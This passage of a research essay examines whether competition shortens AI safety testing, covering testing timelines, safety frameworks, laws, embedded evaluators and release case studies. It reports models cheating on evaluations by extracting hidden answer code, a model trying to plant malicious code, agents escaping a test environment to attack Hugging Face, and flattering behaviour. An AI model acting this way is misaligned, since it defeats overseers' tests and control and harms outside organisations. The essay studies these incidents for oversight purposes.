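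The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. The researchers couldn't read people's requests, so they don't know whether the loyal users had found a solution to a previously unsolved problem. Early users may also stay longer because they are more enthusiastic, or because they had several months to build around the model before a better one appeared. Later groups had newer alternatives almost from the start.

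The measure also counts a customer who moves from one Claude model to its successor as lost, because it tracks models rather than developers. It could therefore greatly understate customers' loyalty to developers. But a model can be popular without keeping its users. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the most heavily used models on OpenRouter, but none of its groups of users stayed for long.

Several groups of DeepSeek users also shrank and then grew again, which Aubakirova and colleagues interpret as people trying other models and returning because DeepSeek suited them better. Those users came back by choice, so a developer with a better offer could presumably win them over. DeepSeek lost its early dominance among open models. Two of its models accounted for more than half of open-model use on OpenRouter in late 2024, but a year later no open model had more than a quarter.

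Even if being first to solve a problem does secure customers, under this explanation they stay because changing their software would be expensive, not because their feedback has improved the model. A different developer can also gain the advantage each time models become capable of something new, and in these records Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gained it once.

The chance to win lasting customers by being the first to do a job could push developers to release early. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that this chance is brief, because once several models can do the job, customers have little reason to commit to any of them. A developer that expects a rival to reach the same ability next month loses more by waiting than it would in a slower market. But the customers who stay are the ones for whom the model works, so a developer that releases a model before it can do the job may still lose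 customers to the first model that can.

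## Records of testing before release, and the rules on it

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently cut the time staff and other testers had to evaluate the safety of new models from months to days. The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the matter, also said the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

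When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks. The updated framework relies partly on automated tests that OpenAI can run often, with experts checking that they measure the right things. The accusation and the reply could both be true, since a company with tools that speed up testing can still test less because it is in a hurry.

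The newspaper's sources described one company at one moment, so records of many releases give a better idea of whether testing has shrunk as competition has grown.

### How long outside testers had

Developers seldom publish how long their own staff test a model, but they or their outside testers sometimes state how long those testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen, collects these statements. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results, so some entries may be wrong.

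The testers include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio assesses biological risks.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruited experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before release |
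| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
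| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The biggest drop came between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview four months later, but the early and late entries measure different things. The entries for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover long campaigns in which experts tried one unfinished version after another. Most of the later entries cover a single group's work on a nearly finished model, so OpenAI could have kept up its long campaigns and still produced the later numbers. The drop does fit the idea that competition shortened testing, since OpenAI began recruiting GPT-4's testers in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and had many close rivals by late 2024.

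Testing times have not fallen steadily since September 2024. The time METR had to test OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks. The leading models were becoming closer substitutes over the same period, so competition can't be the only thing that determines testing time. Anthropic's outside testers usually had about a week, and AISI's time fell from eight days to three working days between two successive Opus models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

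In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The article doesn't specify how many testers said this or which developers they meant. METR (2026) lists the kinds of access it had to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, but not how long that access lasted.

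Outsiders seem to do more testing in total than they did in 2023, although each tester may have less time. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of that year. It then seems to have had no special access for some time, according to the blog AI Lab Watch. In the first eleven months of 2026, METR published two pre-release evaluations, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the results of two three-week attempts to defeat companies' internal monitoring.

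The list has entries for only three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There are no figures for developers that give outsiders no access or don't say how much they give, so the industry's average access could be lower than the table suggests.

### More frequent releases and missing system cards

The first two OpenAI models on the list, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, came out 14 months apart, in March 2023 and May 2024. From then until GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the average gap was about three and a half months. The actual gaps between releases were shorter, because the list leaves out models with no recorded testing time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 just 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5.

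When releases are closer together, a long test takes up a larger share of the time between them. A four-week test of a finished model would have taken up 38% of those 73 days. But a developer can test one model while training the next, and a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may need less testing. A company that tests six small updates for a week each may know as much about its products as one that tests a single large update for six weeks.

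System cards report a developer's tests of a model, but some have come out after the public could already use the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. A developer that publishes no card may still have tested its model, but outsiders can't check.

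A card can also be published on time but contain little information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' written safety plans, gives one developer 21% for openness about its test results. That developer promises a card with every new release, but its cards include only scores on public benchmarks. It gets 10% for having outsiders repeat the tests of its safeguards, because it describes outside experts only as a supplement to its own staff.

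### What testers can do in the time they have

The main problem with a short testing period is that testers may underestimate a model. To find out what it can do, they have to write suitable tasks, give it tools and try different ways of prompting it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that short evaluations lack depth because testers have too little time for this work. METR said the same about its own evaluation of o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had used only simple tools and expected that more effort would bring out better performance.

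Short testing periods sometimes leave questions unanswered. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen's list, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop.

But extra days don't help much if testers can't use them. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits. Larger tests also need more computing power. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where attackers buy them.

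A model can also make a test result unreliable by cheating. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on these tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate for this model depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts.

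| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Another week with the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating. METR also wanted to know whether models were learning to hide bad behaviour better. It calls this "impossible to validate" in ordinary pre-release testing, because checking it requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

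Some measures of thoroughness have improved. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, lists nine outside groups that tested one developer's AI for risks ranging from biological weapons to deception. None had continuous access for more than three weeks, but nine groups working for two weeks each may find more than one group working for two months, particularly if they have different expertise.

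Developers may also cut back on outside tests for reasons other than haste. During a cybersecurity test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations while it tightened its controls, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The number of outside tests would fall during such a pause, but that drop would not be evidence of competitive pressure.

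### What racing did to research on proteins

The testing records can't isolate the effect of competition from everything else that changed between 2023 and 2026. The best evidence that racing lowers quality comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and credit goes mostly to whoever publishes a shape first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied whether this makes scientists hurry.

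In a model much like the release rule above, a scientist who keeps working on a project improves it but risks being beaten to publication. Projects with the most scientific potential attract the most scientists, so the model predicts that the most promising projects will be the most rushed and have the lowest quality.

Hill and Stein tested this with records from the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that holds objective quality measures for each structure. To predict which projects would attract competition, they estimated each structure's potential from information available before the work was done. Structures with higher potential did attract more competition, and scientists finished them faster but at lower quality.

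That pattern could also arise if the most important proteins were harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. These scientists' work on promising proteins suffered less, which suggests that the race caused at least part of the damage, since difficulty alone should have affected both groups equally. They estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, counting from the archive's founding in 1971.

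The study makes it more plausible that AI developers cut corners when rivals are close. It doesn't support the idea that they do so to get user feedback, since the scientists were racing for credit. Developers also have different incentives from scientists, because they can patch a model after release and can lose customers over a bad launch. Hill and Stein had a large archive with an agreed measure of quality and a comparison group under less pressure, whereas AI has a few dozen major releases, no agreed measure of safety, and hardly any leading developers that are content to release late.

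### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Some developers' safety rules take competition into account. In the April 2025 update to its safety framework, OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective". In the same update, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

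The case for such a clause is that withholding a dangerous ability achieves little once it is freely available elsewhere. If anyone can already get instructions for an attack from a rival's model, blocking those instructions in ChatGPT mostly inconveniences honest users and sends customers to the less careful company.

OpenAI's clause is less likely to cause a downward spiral than it first appears, because if two developers each had to stay more protective than the other, neither could be the first to weaken its safeguards. The danger comes from a developer with no such rule, whose weakest release could lower the standard for everyone else. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the clause's conditions are met, and would do so while losing customers to a rival. Increases in risk that look small to each company can add up if several make the same judgement.

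Like OpenAI, Anthropic left room in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, the company's adoption of some measures depended on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

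These clauses cover safeguards, such as filters and security against theft, but not the length of testing. They are good evidence that developers expect rivals' conduct to affect their own, but they don't show whether any company has used such a clause. If OpenAI used its clause, its conditions would require it to say so publicly.

### What the law requires before release

Most of the new laws require developers to publish a safety framework and report what they have done. None of the laws in the table sets a minimum testing period.

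| Law | Start | Main duties | Minimum testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | None |
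| EU AI Act | Commission's powers since August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable general-purpose models and reduce their risks | None in the Act; at least 20 business days suggested in a voluntary code |

SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A company could comply with this disclosure rule by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. It must follow its own safety framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

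The law makes developers' promises enforceable but doesn't specify what they must promise. A framework that promised two months of outside testing would bind its developer more tightly than one that promised three days, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. OpenAI now has a Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal obligations, and a Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond them. The competitor clause appears in the announcement of the Preparedness Framework.

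SB 53 does cover models that the public can't use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This applies even if a company keeps its best model for its own research, though again the law doesn't set a standard for the quality of the assessment.

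New York's RAISE Act also covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could reveal that a company had broken its own testing rules, but if the company releases a model every few months, the public would often already have the model by then.

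The EU comes closest to setting a testing standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

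The Act doesn't specify a testing period, but under the code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most severe risks and test methods, according to miclchen's list. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before its release, though METR's active work took only three weeks. Every other period in the table since September 2024 was shorter. These periods are for outside testers, and a developer's own staff may have had longer.

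Requiring four weeks of testing would have drawbacks beyond the delay. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that a model can change a good deal in 20 business days, so the testers may be studying a version that nobody will use. If the developer froze the model during testing, it would lose four weeks of improvements as well as four weeks of sales. Either way, a rule that applied to every developer would at least keep careful developers from falling behind because others were careless.

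Governments can also slow a release without a law that sets a testing period. In June 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The public therefore had the system card before it had the models. In its launch announcement, OpenAI accepted the restriction as a short-term step but objected to making it the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from users and people who defend computer systems.

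### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Outside testers have mostly depended on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", and blamed this for short testing periods and limited access. Under METR's agreement on GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI's review changed none of the conclusions, but METR warned that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

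Testing a finished model just before release also misses dangers that arise earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have prevented this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees, so they can also examine how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs.

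In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

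Anthropic soon used that power on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Competition can therefore reduce what the public learns from a test even if it doesn't shorten the test.

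The number of redactions is a poor measure of independence, however. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, although it could have vetoed it. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, so they knew fewer secrets. Under the new terms, METR learned much more and could tell readers that Anthropic had withheld important evidence.

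OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also publish some findings.

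Critics say this is much less than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he also spoke of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

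OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from what it publishes, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

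Embedded evaluators could ease the conflict between testing and speed, because even four months of work during training needn't delay a release, while four weeks of work on a finished model usually would. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on models in training and internal use, so they don't replace tests of the final product, its filters and the tools that come with it. Developers would still have to decide how long to spend on those tests after the model was ready to sell.

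## Case reports of early and delayed releases

Companies rarely explain publicly how they choose a release date. Most of what outsiders know about individual launches comes from leaked memos, lawsuits and employees who spoke to reporters, and most of it concerns OpenAI. These accounts can reveal motives that a system card leaves out, but they can also be slanted by plaintiffs who want to win or companies that want to look careful.

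### ChatGPT and the chatbots that followed it

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it warned in its launch post that the model usually guessed what people meant instead of asking, sometimes followed harmful instructions and could show bias. The company used a separate filter to catch unsafe content but expected it to miss some. Its safeguards also drew on lessons from earlier models, including GPT-3.

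Some OpenAI employees doubted that ChatGPT was ready. Altman pushed for the launch to beat competitors and to see how people would use it, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was building a chatbot. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time that Google's DeepMind had also recently described Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human feedback and could look things up online.

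ChatGPT wrote fluently but often got facts wrong, and by February 2023 Wikipedia's *ChatGPT* article described the chatbot's accuracy as uneven. The launch did OpenAI little obvious damage beyond the strain of serving more than a million users within days.

OpenAI openly gave user feedback as a motive for releasing ChatGPT. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that the company saw ChatGPT as a "research preview" and hoped to use public feedback to fix some of its flaws. But nobody at OpenAI was prepared for a hit. Since the company expected few users, it couldn't have been counting on their data to keep it ahead for years. It probably wanted feedback to find faults rather than to start a data feedback loop before its rivals.

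Microsoft added a chatbot based on an OpenAI model to Bing in February 2023 to compete with Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Microsoft admitted users gradually from a waiting list, but the chatbot soon told a *New York Times* reporter to leave his spouse, as Briefly recounts. The company found that long conversations could confuse the model, so it limited them to five turns. The Bing team wrote that it couldn't build such a product in the laboratory alone and needed people to use it. The incident did Microsoft no obvious lasting harm.

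Google's managers declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared, according to *The New York Times*. On 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google was still testing Bard with a limited group and didn't open it more widely until late March. Anyone could have caught the error by checking one sentence, so the error is better evidence of hurried marketing than of hurried model testing.

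Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that the company would combine outside feedback with its own tests. Despite its bad start, Bard, now called Gemini, is ChatGPT's largest competitor.

### GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The launch was the first big chance to apply the company's new Preparedness Framework and its tests for catastrophic risks, such as the model helping someone carry out a biological attack. Employees expected the model to pass. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun, according to a July 2024 *Washington Post* investigation reprinted by the Sun Journal.

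Google was due to present its new Gemini model on 14 May. In a *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that Altman learned of this date and brought GPT-4o's release forward from later in the year to beat Google by one day. They also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed part of the story to the *Post*, saying that the catastrophic-risk tests took a single week, which was enough to complete them, but that the timing was "squeezed". The team had practised for several weeks, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that it could start as soon as the model was ready. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would keep the launch date but release an earlier version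 of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

Later lawsuits make a stronger claim. The Raine family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for a week instead of months to beat Gemini, and the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation. The *Post* reported a week of tests but not that OpenAI had planned months of them. OpenAI's submission to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 outside testers with access to successive versions of the model for several months before release. Both accounts can be accurate, because the outside testers worked on unfinished versions and the preparedness team had one week with the final model.

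The connection between that week and the harm in the Raine case is weak. The compressed tests looked for catastrophic risks, and running them for longer probably wouldn't have revealed how the model behaved in months of conversation with a suicidal teenager. The family's own evidence suggests a different weakness, which is that a company testing only with single prompts could miss failures in longer conversations even if it tested for a year. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with single prompts, the model handled every request for self-harm instructions correctly. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that the model's success rate in conversations with several turns was 73.5%.

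OpenAI also had eleven months to fix the model between its launch and Adam Raine's death. His family allege that the company's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ever ending a conversation, and that OpenAI loosened its rules on self-harm again in February 2025. If these allegations are true, the hurry to release the model in May 2024 is at most part of the explanation.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in court that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT and evaded its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. It also says that GPT-4o went through extensive mental-health testing before launch, Times of AI reports. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats,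 but doesn't discuss how long the company tested the model.

The launch also damaged OpenAI's relations with its safety staff. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more capable AI, resigned a few days later and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The complaint links the departure of Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to the rushed launch. But Sutskever had been absent since November 2023, after voting to remove Altman and then changing his mind, so he had at least one other reason to leave.

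User data helped make GPT-4o popular. OpenAI trained the model on people's choices between pairs of answers, which it asked ChatGPT users to make millions of times a day, according to passages from *The Wall Street Journal* that ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Versions trained heavily on these choices didn't improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. OpenAI was already collecting the choices from ChatGPT users, so it didn't need to launch GPT-4o early to get them.

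The alleged launch date is also weak evidence that OpenAI released early to gain user data. Launching one day before Google would give OpenAI one extra day of data, which is worth almost nothing, but it could put OpenAI in the headlines first.

### The flattering update of April 2025

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers didn't explicitly report sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, *Khaleej Times*' reprint of a *New York Times* article, gives a somewhat different account. Three employees told *The New York Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion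 never became a formal objection.

OpenAI doesn't mention a rival in its account of the decision. The update was one of a series of improvements to a model already in use, and no outside deadline is known to have set its release date.

OpenAI had run automatic tests of the update's abilities and behaviour, with good results, and had asked experts to spend time talking to it. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. Users given the new version, which employees called HH, liked it and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. None of the tests measured sycophancy. The expert testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it.

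The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In the meantime, people used a model that could encourage impulsive decisions and reinforce negative emotions. Nobody has measured how much harm this caused. Adam Raine died before the update, so it played no part in his death, although his family allege that earlier versions also flattered users.

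The flattering update did not visibly reduce ChatGPT's market share, since its share of chatbot website visits was higher in May 2025 than in February. When users forgive a bad update so quickly, a developer has little reason to delay the next one, though many people may not have noticed the flattery or may have enjoyed it.

User feedback mattered more in this case than in any of the others. OpenAI trained the update partly on users' ratings and approved it partly because users liked it in live tests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. But OpenAI didn't need to hurry to get that feedback, and another week of the same tests would probably have produced the same reassuring results. The episode is therefore good evidence that learning from approval can make a model worse, as in the experiments on simulated and real users, but poor evidence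 that competition for feedback shortens testing.

The case also shows that staged release can fail. OpenAI gave the update to a small group first, but this did not protect other users because the company was measuring whether people liked the model. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even when users react well, and to let volunteers try some updates before release.

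OpenAI still had an incentive to make ChatGPT agreeable. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure, according to a *New York Times* report cited by The Decoder. GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had added stricter safeguards to the model but also restored a warmer tone, because people missed GPT-4o's friendliness.

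### The response to Gemini 3 in December 2025

OpenAI knew by late November 2025 that Google had caught up. Google had released Gemini 3 and added it to many of its products the same day. On 1 December, Altman sent employees a "code red" memo calling this "a critical time for ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2025). On 11 December, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

Reporters and OpenAI disagree about whether competition rushed the release of GPT-5.2. OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December but moved it forward because of competitors, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. Some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve it (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the model had been in development for months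 and that the code red had helped but wasn't why it came out that week (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI said selected customers, including the note-taking company Notion and the legal software company Harvey, had used GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so a working version existed before the memo. Altman could still have brought the release forward. If OpenAI had planned to launch by the end of December, it moved the date by no more than 20 days. The customers mainly tested how useful the model was at work, so their use doesn't show how thoroughly anyone tested its safety. Simo said the model had improved on nearly every dimension of safety OpenAI measured.

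None of these reports describes a serious fault caused by the timing. The clearest harm was to OpenAI's other products. Altman postponed advertising and a personal assistant, and Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that he wanted to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks. A hurried launch can therefore delay a company's other work. The launch of GPT-5.2 also didn't stop Google, and ChatGPT's share of chatbot website visits kept falling that winter, though it might have fallen further without the new model.

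In his memo, Altman wanted OpenAI to make "better use of user signals" and to top leaderboards such as LM Arena, according to Tangermann in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. This is the clearest sign in any of the cases that OpenAI's chief executive saw user feedback as a way to compete with a rival. It supports the claim that feedback can lock in a leading model, at least as something Altman believed. It is weaker evidence that feedback pushes developers to release early, because OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of users and could collect these signals without a new model.

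### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

The main case from 2026 involved testing rather than a public release. In November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that had escaped from a testing environment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, but removed safeguards while testing the models in a flawed environment.

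The lawyers blame a culture that put "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety. They allege that OpenAI failed to supervise the agents, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that some had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it several days later. They don't claim that OpenAI skipped its tests, since the attack happened during testing, and they don't tie the attack to a particular competitor or launch date.

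The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Most of the harm fell on other organisations, whose computers the agents entered without permission. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

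Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If he is right, haste can cause harm before a company releases anything. User feedback can't have been the immediate motive, because the public wasn't using the models involved. Another reason for speed, which the lawyers mention, is that developers want AI models to build the next generation of models.

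### Models that companies held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but didn't release it. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it chose to use the model for safety research instead, and that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. No rival had yet released a comparable chatbot, so Anthropic gave up a chance to be first. Its researchers tested Claude during the delay, and the company released it to customers in March 2023, after others had narrowed the gap.

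Anthropic didn't prevent a race by holding Claude back. If Hao and Warzel's report is right, rumours of the chatbot helped push OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. A company may keep a model private to avoid provoking its rivals, but rivals that hear about it may assume that a launch is close. A similar danger arises in models of races with hidden capabilities.

By delaying Claude, Anthropic may have lost the chance to release the public's first chatbot and gain a lasting lead. ChatGPT came out three and a half months before Claude and still had about 4.5 times as many monthly users in May 2026. But ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, and Anthropic was a young company with less money, so an earlier Claude launch might have reached few people.

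Kahn notes that by late 2025 Claude had overtaken OpenAI's models among business customers on some measures, so any loss from waiting was temporary in that market. Anthropic did this without having collected the first wave of chatbot conversations. This is evidence against strong lock-in through early user data, although it doesn't show that the company gained anything by waiting.

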